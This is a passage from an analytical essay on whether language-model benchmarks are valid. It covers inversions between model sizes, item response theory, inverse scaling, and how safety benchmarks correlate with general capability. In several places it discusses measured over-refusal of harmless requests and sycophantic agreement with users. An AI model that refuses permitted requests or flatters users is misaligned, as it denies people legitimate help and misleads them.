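Despite the name, a higher score is better. A benchmark with no inversions scores 1, an inversion rate of 5% gives 0.55, and a rate of 10% gives 0.30. The 12 affects how far apart the scores are, but not how the benchmarks rank. Qian and colleagues call a score above 0.6 good and treat one below 0.4 as a sign of significant problems.

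ARC, the set of science questions, got the best score, 0.87, which corresponds to inversions in about 1% of comparisons. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, got 0.36 (8.5%), and SIQA came last with 0.23 (12%).

The MMLU-Pro figure is probably wrong. Another table in the paper gives scores of 0.51 to 0.57 for the four model families, and the combined score can't lie outside that range. SIQA's family scores (0.20 to 0.27) fit its total, but its bootstrap interval, 0.47 to 0.51, is well above them. I would treat these numbers as rough.

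### How guessing lowers the score

Guessing can produce inversions even when nothing is wrong with the questions. If both models guess among four options, the larger one is wrong and the smaller one is right in 18.75% of comparisons (3/4 × 1/4), which gives a score of 0.11. With ten options, the inversion rate is 9% and the score is 0.34.

The same problem occurs when models know some of the answers. Suppose the larger model knows 60% of the answers, including every answer the smaller one knows, and both guess on the remaining 40%. With four options, inversions make up 0.4 × 18.75% = 7.5% of comparisons and the score is 0.41. With ten options, the score is 0.65. If the models have to write out an answer they can't guess, it is 1. Changing the format can therefore move the score from nearly failing to perfect, even if the models' knowledge stays the same.

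Guessing might even explain SIQA's score. Its questions have three options, and Llama 3.1 70B gets 49.6% right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows about 24% of the answers. A smaller model that knew no answers the 70B model didn't would then produce inversions on about 17% of the items. The Llama pair's score of 0.21 corresponds to inversions on 13%. Guessing alone could therefore produce more inversions than Qian and colleagues found, though they attribute SIQA's low scores to "inherent design issues". On MMLU-Pro, the same calculation for the same models gives 3.3%, while their score corresponds to 5.6%, so guessing explains only part of the inversions there.

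Very hard and very easy benchmarks have an advantage on this measure because they leave little room for inversions, where the smaller model solves a problem that the larger one fails. The Llama pair has a perfect 1.00 on AIME 2024 because the smaller model solved none of the problems, so no inversion was possible. On ARC, the larger Llama model gets 94% right, so an inversion is possible on only the remaining 6% of items.

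### Item discrimination

Counting inversions treats every pair of models alike, whether they are close in ability or far apart. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, instead places all models on one scale of ability and draws a curve for each item. The curve shows how the chance of a correct answer changes with ability. A common formula for it is the two-parameter model:

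$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of getting the item right. The item's discrimination, $a$, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The table shows three items of the same difficulty ($b = 0$) and how often a model with ability 1 would fail an item that a model with ability −1 passes.

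| Discrimination | Chance correct at ability −1 | At ability 0 | At ability 1 | Chance of an inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% | 14% |
| −1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 53% |

The first item separates the two models well, and the second only weakly. On the third, the stronger model is more likely to fail than the weaker one. A wrong answer key can produce this pattern, because better models pick the answer marked as correct less often.

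A simpler measure of discrimination is the correlation between models' results on an item and their scores on the rest of the benchmark. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculated it for 567 MMLU items and 66 models. One item had a correlation of 0.84, and the share of models that got it right rose steadily with their scores on the other items. On two other items, with correlations near or below zero, models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse. MMLU-Pro had far fewer such items, although some remained after its expert review.

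A question's discrimination can differ between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated discrimination for translations of the same school maths problems. The correlation between two languages averaged only 0.10, and it was slightly negative between English and Japanese. The paper attributes this to the wording in each language, though noisy estimates would also lower the correlations. Either way, a developer who picks questions for their discrimination in English can't assume that the translations will discriminate as well.

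The two-parameter model also assumes that AI models have a single order of ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a model with higher ability gets a higher predicted chance of success on every item, but real models can differ in which items they do well on. If one model is better at algebra and another at geometry, some good items will appear to break the order.

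### Twenty answers to every question

A single correct answer may be a lucky guess. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 answers from each model to each question, using three sets of six models. They ranked the models by measured performance on the benchmark, then looked for questions that a stronger model got right less often than a weaker one, by more than chance would explain. Two models that both guess have about the same success rate, so guessing alone should rarely produce such a gap.

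The results varied widely by benchmark. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the test flagged 48% to 58% of the items, depending on the set of models. On MATH it flagged 4% to 8%. The test is designed to flag up to 5% of items even if none breaks the order, so chance could explain most of the flags on MATH but clearly not those on GPQA. On GSM8K, the rate ranged from 4% with the Qwen2.5 models to 28% with a mix of model families.

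The choice of models matters for individual items too. When Hu and colleagues kept only three of the six models, including the strongest and the weakest, the test led to the same decision as with all six on 66% to 95% of the items. Because the models are ranked by the benchmark's own scores, the study checks whether the items are consistent with one another and provides no outside evidence about which model is stronger.

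### Keeping only the best items

Qian and colleagues shortened their benchmarks to 35% of the items by first removing items with an individual alignment score of 0.15 or lower, then keeping those that separated models best. With ten pairs of models, an item can have at most one inversion and still pass the first step.

The ranking on the short version agreed with the full one at a Kendall's tau of 0.93, but a random 35% of the items reached 0.91. Careful selection therefore hardly improved agreement with the full ranking, though it did improve agreement between repeated draws, as mentioned earlier.

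That advantage is partly circular. When Qian and colleagues kept only the items without inversions, 58% of the total, rankings from repeated draws agreed perfectly. Within a model family they had to agree, because no remaining item favoured a smaller model. But their agreement with the full ranking, which they were supposed to reproduce, fell to 0.87.

They also tested the short version on three models that had not been used to choose the items, the Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their ranks among 14 models changed by one place on average, and the three stayed in the same order. This is a weak test, because their average scores on the full benchmarks were so far apart (4%, 31% and 47%) that almost any selection of items would keep them in order.

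Five pairs of models swapped order in the overall ranking, and in all five the larger model overtook the smaller one. For example, the base model with 32 billion parameters passed a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Qwen3-8B dropped from second place to fourth, behind two models at least four times its size. The larger models may really be better in a way the discarded items had hidden, or the selection of items may simply favour larger models. The data don't show which explanation is correct.

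The main problem with using a known-groups check to choose items is that it builds the expected order of models into the benchmark. If a developer removes the items that stronger models fail, the benchmark can no longer provide evidence for that order or reveal weaknesses that stronger models really have.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports a public contest that found 11 datasets with this pattern. Suggested causes include models imitating undesirable patterns in the training data and repeating memorized text instead of following instructions.

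One of the winning tasks, hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $10 is worth taking, even if it ends up losing. The prompt first shows several solved examples in which the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how small models scored near chance on the question that followed, while larger models scored below chance. The larger models had apparently learned from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome.

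*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models and found that the decline reversed on six of the eleven tasks. Adding one solved example to the prompt removed the steady decline on all eleven. An item that weaker models do better on today may favor stronger models a year later, which is a reason to keep it in the benchmark.

For some concepts, a benchmark should be able to detect inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) mentions earlier studies in which larger models showed more social bias on BBQ and repeated more falsehoods on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Removing the questions that larger models failed from TruthfulQA would have also removed the finding that they repeated more falsehoods.

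The best recent evidence comes from models that handle images and text. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, gave 19 of them 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks and compared larger and smaller models of the same family on each category of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%, they found a reversal, meaning that the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one. In one of the most extreme reversals, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% on jigsaw puzzles, 22 points more than one with 32 billion.

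Many of the 375 reversals may be noise, as only 133 are statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Reversals were rare between the smallest and largest models of a family (9 of 666 comparisons). The expected order is therefore fairly reliable when the size gap is huge, but much less so between neighbouring sizes.

Saxena and two co-authors also examined 127 questions that the smaller model had passed and the larger one had failed. By majority vote, they judged that the larger model was wrong on 84.3% of them and that the other 15.7% were ambiguous or wrongly marked. Removing all 127 would have thrown out about five sound questions for every bad one. Some of the smaller models' correct answers were no doubt lucky guesses, but that is no reason to delete a sound question.

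Sometimes the prompt causes stronger models to score lower than weaker ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models did better on average than large ones. Asking for short answers to those problems raised the large models' accuracy by 26 points and lowered the small models' by 3. On the GSM8K problems, large models went from 13 points behind to 8 points ahead. Part of the gain may come from retesting large models on problems they had just failed, since any new prompt gives them a second chance. Still, changing the instructions changed how the models ranked on the same questions, so deleting the questions would have been the wrong fix.

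### Inspect first, then remove

When weaker models do better than stronger ones on an item, the item is sometimes flawed. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the assumption behind any total score, that one ability drives the results. If so, models that get one item right should tend to get the others right, and no item should correlate negatively with the rest. Truong and colleagues looked for items that broke this rule in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of those flagged.

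Such mistakes can change a ranking. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place on GSM8K after other researchers corrected the benchmark. But they also show that the assumption can fail, because sound items can also correlate negatively if a benchmark draws on two abilities and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used 114 models and fitted two curves to each of about 19,000 items. One curve assumed that an extremely strong model would always agree with the answer key, and the other that it never would. Land and Bikel flagged an item if the second curve fitted better. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and judged that 95% of those with a clear best answer had a wrong key, though it may share some of the tested models' errors.

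This is compatible with the finding by Saxena and colleagues' reviewers that most of the questions were fine, because the two studies flagged questions on different evidence. Saxena and colleagues looked at questions that one larger model got wrong and one smaller model got right, which can easily happen with a sound question. Land and Bikel ranked questions by a pattern across 114 models, in which more able models were less likely to answer correctly. That pattern is much stronger evidence of a wrong answer key, and a count based on ten pairs of models can't provide it.

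Even that pattern can mislead. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a subset whose questions two independent experts had each answered correctly. Weaker models seemed to guess on these items, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. The models' answers would look the same if the answer key were wrong, so Land and Bikel call their list "a review queue and not a relabeling".

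Reviewers can choose the right repair by looking at the question, the answers and the scoring. Among their flagged items, Hu and colleagues found duplicate options, wrong answer keys, and a case where their own software had extracted the wrong reference answer from a MATH problem. Developers should fix the first two in the benchmark and the third in the code. If the question and its scoring are sound, the question should stay, and developers can report the stronger models' failure as a finding. The work is manageable, since Land and Bikel flagged only 874 items, under 5% of the total.

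## Does it measure its own concept or only general ability?

Passing a known-groups check doesn't show which concept a benchmark measures, because larger models are better at most things. To find out, developers have to compare its scores with scores on other benchmarks, including some that measure the same concept and some that measure different concepts.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed a design for this comparison in 1959. Researchers measure several concepts (or "traits"), each with the same set of methods, and arrange the correlations between all the tests in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They vary the method because scores on two tests can correlate for reasons unrelated to their subject, such as some people being good at multiple-choice exams.

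Suppose a developer wants to know whether benchmarks can measure reasoning and fairness separately. The developer writes two benchmarks for each concept, one multiple-choice and one open-ended, and runs many models on all four. An LLM judge marks the open-ended answers. In the invented results below, the numbers in brackets are each benchmark's correlation with a repeat of itself.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, open-ended | Fairness, multiple choice | Fairness, open-ended |
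|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.95) | | | |
| Reasoning, open-ended | 0.75 | (0.90) | | |
| Fairness, multiple choice | 0.35 | 0.15 | (0.92) | |
| Fairness, open-ended | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | (0.88) |

The two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.75 and the two fairness benchmarks at 0.70 despite their different formats, which is evidence of convergent validity. Correlations between reasoning and fairness benchmarks are at most 0.35, which supports discriminant validity. Sharing a format raises the correlation between benchmarks of different concepts by about 0.2.

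If instead the pairs that share only a format correlated at 0.7 and the pairs that share only a concept at 0.3, the scores would depend more on the format than on the concept. If all six correlations were around 0.7, the four benchmarks would probably be measuring one general ability. The figures in brackets could be just as high in either case, so repeating the benchmarks wouldn't reveal either problem.

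### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Existing benchmarks don't come in sets that test every concept in every format, so Desai and colleagues adapted the idea. They collected 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks and gave each a concept label based on what its developers said it measured. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. The safety labels were refusal (declining harmful requests), over-refusal (declining harmless ones), safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias.

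They ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 items per benchmark, then dropped eight benchmarks. On four of these, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale. On the other four, the models ranked differently than in HELM, an earlier large comparison, apparently because many answers were in the wrong format. For example, bAbI, one of the latter four, told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of its items needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

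Desai and colleagues computed Spearman's correlation between the model rankings for every pair of the 48 remaining benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed fairly well, but those with the same safety label agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Among the refusal, safety detection and bias benchmarks, many pairs had correlations close to zero or negative. A company that replaced one bias benchmark with another could therefore get a very different ranking.

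The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark agreed about as well as two reasoning benchmarks did. Excluding summarization, which was distinct from the other capabilities, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a label. These benchmarks have convergent validity but lack discriminant validity, like the 1930s test of social intelligence that mostly measured mental alertness.

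Four of the safety concepts (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour) correlated more strongly with capability than with other safety concepts, ignoring the sign, but the difference was only 0.04, so I wouldn't make much of it.

These results mostly hold for both older and newer models. Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024 and repeated nine main tests on each half. Eight gave the same result in both halves, and the ninth pointed the same way but was no longer statistically clear. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models (0.38, compared with 0.21 among the older ones).

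### One trait or two?

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly overall and still differ in which items each model gets right, so Desai and colleagues also compared 37 benchmarks item by item. They used the item response formula with the same discrimination for every item. For each pair of benchmarks A and B, they fitted one version that gives each model a single ability and another that gives it separate abilities for the items in A and the items in B.

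Suppose a model gets 90% right on A and 30% on B, and all the items are equally hard for models in general. If the formula uses only one ability, its best prediction is about 60% on both. Adding a second ability lets it match both scores. If the model had scored 60% on each, the second ability wouldn't improve the prediction.

To see which version predicted better, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and fitted both versions to the rest. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The test statistic is the gain from using two abilities:

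$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{two abilities}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{one ability}}$$

A value near zero means that one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both from the same safety concept (average) | 0.032 |
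| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge improves the predictions less than separating two reasoning benchmarks from each other does. By this measure, two refusal benchmarks also differ from each other more than a reasoning benchmark differs from a knowledge benchmark.

The published confidence intervals are often 0.002 wide or less, but they come from resampling items, so they don't show how much the values would change with another 53 models. The formula is also too simple for some of the benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption of equal discrimination on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all of them. If the items in A discriminate more sharply than those in B, separate abilities can improve the fit even when both benchmarks measure the same thing, because they let the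 models spread further apart on A. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that benchmark data often differ from the human test data these methods were made for.

The two kinds of analysis sometimes give conflicting results. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, rank models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.57, but their ΔAUC is 0.063, about as high as the average for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues report this conflict without treating either result as decisive.

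### Are refusal and over-refusal separate?

A model that refuses every request, including harmless ones such as how to kill a computer process, gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch this failure. Desai and colleagues scored both kinds of benchmark so that higher is better and found an average correlation of −0.42 between them. They present this pair as the study's clearest success because it also has the highest ΔAUC of any two concepts.

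The success is partly a matter of definition. Suppose models differed only in caution, and more cautious models refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. Models with better refusal scores would then have worse over-refusal scores, and one number would predict both. But the single-ability formula would predict badly, because it assumes that more ability raises the chance of success on every item, and ΔAUC would be large. Desai and colleagues recognized this problem for privacy and unsafe behaviour and reversed those scores before comparing them with capability, but they don't mention doing the same for over-refusal.

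Results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues support the view that refusal and over-refusal benchmarks measure the same trait in opposite directions. Across 134 models, estimated abilities on the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with estimated abilities on OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark. The researchers treat all three as measures of "refusal strictness", with OR-Bench-Hard scored in reverse.

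The over-refusal benchmarks are still useful because even a correlation of −0.77 allows for some models that refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which is what people want. In Desai and colleagues' data, the correlation was −0.51 among the older models and −0.30 among the newer ones. Newer models may be better at telling the two kinds of request apart, but with about 26 models in each half, the difference could be chance.

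### Does the scoring format matter more than the concept?

Bias benchmarks come close to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several of them give separate scores for gender and race. If "gender bias" is a single concept, a model's gender score on BBQ should agree with its gender score on another benchmark. But scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed far better than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. Some extra agreement within a benchmark is natural, because its gender and race scores share their wording, task and scoring formula, but a gap this large leaves little evidence that the benchmarks measure a common "gender bias".

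Desai and colleagues also sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by format: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by an LLM judge. They then ran a regression to predict each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between judge-scored benchmarks and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

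I think this result is less damning than it looks. All the judge-scored benchmarks in the comparison measure refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks are judge-scored, so the comparison can hardly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of measuring refusal. The reasoning and comprehension benchmarks rank models similarly, and none of them uses a judge, so the regression attributes their agreement to format, though shared ability could explain it just as well.

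The one exception is SGBench's multiple-choice version of a refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal benchmarks. This version correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. Perhaps picking the safer of two options tests whether a model recognizes a safe answer, while an open request tests whether it gives one. Separating the effects of format and concept would require writing the same refusal and reasoning questions in each format, as in the invented matrix above.

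The same doubt applies to the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables (factors) that could explain a table of correlations. One factor explained 47% of the variation in their eight benchmarks, two explained 69% and three 77%. They chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

The three factors also match differences in how the benchmarks are scored. All four refusal-strictness benchmarks use language models as judges. The two contextual-harm benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones scored by searching the answer for set phrases. The remaining two, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, use other kinds of automatic scorer. Do-Not-Answer is a set of harmful requests and AdvBench is an ordinary refusal benchmark, so by concept both belong with the refusal benchmarks.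 The three factors may be real aspects of safety, but these data can't rule out that they partly reflect differences in scoring.

### When a judge can't keep its criteria apart

An LLM judge can also mix up separate concepts within a single benchmark. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied this on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. Four judges, all old models by now, rated each answer against the baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

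Most of the criteria correlated with each other at more than 0.93, so publishing five separate scores would mostly repeat the same ranking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the same concern about judges that confuse fluency with relevance.

Better models may well write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the judges confused the criteria. Rating one criterion at a time changed the scores but kept the models in the same order, so asking for all the ratings together wasn't the main cause of the correlation. A more direct test would be to edit the answers, for instance by adding a factual error to a well-written one. A judge that can separate the criteria should then lower its rating for correctness but not for style.

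Feuer and colleagues also used a regression to check whether the five ratings explained the overall verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26% of the variation in verdicts remained unexplained. With DeepSeek-R1-32B, 71% was unexplained when it reasoned before answering and about 90% when it didn't. The unexplained variation may come from factors outside the five criteria or from randomness in the verdicts, and the regression can't distinguish between the two.

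Elo-style ratings summarize each model's wins and losses in one number. Converting the verdicts into these ratings made almost all the unexplained variation disappear. Feuer and colleagues say this hides the uncertainty. Some of the variation should disappear, because each rating combines hundreds of verdicts and random errors cancel out. But a consistent preference for something outside the rubric would not cancel out, and the final ranking doesn't show whether there was one.

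### What does BBQ measure?

Desai and colleagues' relabelling test checks whether a benchmark fits another concept better than its own. They take the benchmark's average correlation, ignoring signs, with benchmarks of the suspected concept and subtract its average correlation with the other benchmarks of its own concept. A positive score supports the new label. For example, a bias benchmark with an average correlation of 0.5 with reasoning benchmarks and 0.3 with other bias benchmarks would score 0.2.

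Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks fit another category better than their current one, with positive scores favouring the other category. BBQ accuracy, which is labelled as a measure of bias, scored 0.15 in favour of reasoning, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, scored between −0.62 and −0.52 when tested against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so its current label fits far better than any of those.

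Desai and colleagues also tested DecodingTrust-Fair, in which models predict whether people with various attributes earn more than $50,000 a year. Its correlation with knowledge was 0.14 stronger than its correlation with bias. The correlation with knowledge was negative, possibly because models with more knowledge of real inequality produce larger gaps between groups. This result is less convincing than the one for BBQ because Desai and colleagues chose the hypothesis after seeing the benchmark's correlations in the same data. They had an independent reason to suspect BBQ, since an earlier factor analysis had grouped it with reasoning.

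In a typical BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Questions like this are called ambiguous. Others, called disambiguated, add the missing information, so the model only has to read carefully. Desai and colleagues averaged the accuracy on both kinds.

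That average may hide a difference between the two kinds of question. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored them separately on an older set of models. Scores on the disambiguated questions rose with general capability (a correlation of 0.77), while scores on the ambiguous ones fell slightly (−0.37). Much of BBQ's resemblance to a reasoning test may therefore come from the disambiguated questions, which were included mainly as a control. Reporting the two scores separately would be an easy improvement.

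The relabelling test is also easy to pass here, because the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that almost anything related to general ability would look out of place among them. The test is good evidence that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other bias benchmarks measure bias.

### Safetywashing

In 2024, Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, get a higher score on a supposed safety benchmark, and announce that the new model is safer.

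To measure general capability, they took 12 well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put the scores on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models:

$$\text{capability}_m = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k z_{mk}$$

Here $z_{mk}$ is model $m$'s rescaled score on benchmark $k$, and $w_k$ is that benchmark's weight. This number accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's correlation between this number and the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where higher scores mean safer models.

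| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
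| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the benchmarks in the top four rows track general capability at least as closely as capability benchmarks track one another. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks in the bottom two rows, so scaling up wouldn't have improved those scores.

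Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to correlate with general capability, while scores on benchmarks of how models behave may not. This makes sense, because a model can know that flattery is wrong and still flatter. They rightly add that this distinction doesn't replace calculating a benchmark's correlation with capability.

The scoring formula alone can determine whether a benchmark measures its own concept or mostly general ability. Ren and colleagues measured models' calibration on MMLU, meaning how closely the models' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was 0.20 when calibration was scored by calibration error and 0.96 when it was scored by the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. If one model is always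 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time, both have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that gives false medical information is dangerous, whether or not greater general capability would fix it. But the correlation undermines the claim that someone has made a model safer in a way that ordinary progress wouldn't have. How much the correlation matters also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Ren and colleagues treat TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark, so its correlation with capability looks like a flaw. Desai and colleagues follow HELM and label it a knowledge benchmark, which would be expected to correlate with capability.

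### Separating safety from reasoning

Ren and colleagues decided in advance which benchmarks defined capability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) leaves that to the data. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, collected results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. It then fitted an item response model with several abilities. In the case of two, the formula is

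$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_{1}\theta_{1}+a_{2}\theta_{2}-d)}}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's abilities, $a_1$ and $a_2$ show how much the question depends on each, and $d$ makes it harder or easier. Nobody told the program which benchmark a question belonged to or what it was meant to measure.

The analysis found two main abilities, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. MMLU-Pro scores correlated at 0.97 with reasoning, and HarmBench scores correlated at −0.90 with safety. The safety scale presumably runs from safe to unsafe, since the direction of such a scale is arbitrary and Ai2 describes HarmBench as well aligned with safety. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and −0.06 with safety, which agrees with Desai and colleagues.

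WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning. A model scores well on it by not knowing the answers or refusing to give them, so a weak model looks safe. The test is a reasonable way to measure hazard but a poor way to compare how responsibly two models behave.

Looking at individual questions also shows when a benchmark mixes concepts. Most of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items are harmful requests, which depend on the safety ability, but 250 are harmless requests that depend more on reasoning. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less related to safety than its requests for phishing emails. A developer could therefore report a separate score for each group of questions.

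BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of hidden answers, against 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark. This suggests that the separate abilities it estimates contain information the average misses. But the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the abilities depend on the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. Because most of the ten safety benchmarks are about harmful requests, the "safety" ability mostly reflects refusing such requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found no reasoning factor, but they included no reasoning benchmarks. Their truthfulness factor may just be general ability, because TruthfulQA scores closely followed capability in Ren and colleagues' data.

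### Perhaps abilities really do rise together

The best defence of the capability benchmarks is that reasoning and knowledge may be separate abilities that improve together. Companies train larger models on more data, and the models get better at nearly everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged six to ten because both increase with age. Comparing children of the same age would show that the two are separate traits.

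*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* does something similar with model size. It uses public leaderboard results on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. After removing the part of each score that size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. Size therefore explains some of the overlap, but most of it remains, which isn't surprising because two models of equal size can differ greatly in the quality of their training.

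The thesis also compares factor models. A standard one found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. The thesis's own version, which includes the size of the AI models and rescales the scores, found two more even factors, accounting for 41% and 36%. The thesis attributes the dominant factor mainly to size, but the rescaled version without size gave almost the same split (41% and 37%). The more even split must therefore come mostly from the rescaling, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom of the scale. The new factors also still correlated with size. The number of abilities a study finds can therefore depend on whether the scores are rescaled.

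Desai and colleagues didn't remove general ability from their comparison and suggest that others should. The standard tool is the partial correlation, which estimates how far two benchmarks $x$ and $y$ would still agree among models of equal general ability $g$:

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

A benchmark can measure something distinct from general ability that is barely visible in the raw correlations. Suppose two reasoning benchmarks and a knowledge benchmark each correlate at 0.85 with general ability. The reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.72 with the knowledge benchmark. After controlling for general ability, the two reasoning benchmarks still correlate at 0.28, while their correlation with the knowledge benchmark drops to −0.01.

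Subtracting general ability can also remove too much. Reasoning is probably a large part of general ability, so the subtraction may remove much of what a reasoning benchmark was meant to measure. And if researchers estimate general ability from the same few benchmarks they are checking, they subtract part of each benchmark's score from itself. They should at least estimate it from other benchmarks.

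An experiment would be more convincing than any of these corrections. For example, developers could train a model further on chemistry facts and check whether its knowledge scores rise while its reasoning scores stay the same. If so, the benchmarks distinguish knowledge from reasoning, even if their scores correlate closely across the models on a leaderboard.

### Perhaps safety has several parts

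Low agreement between safety benchmarks may also reflect the nature of a safety concept rather than bad measurement. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to rate newborn babies by adding up five signs. A low correlation between two of the signs wouldn't make the total useless, because the score is meant to summarize different things that matter. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls validation across safety benchmarks "ill-posed", because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm instead of one shared ability.

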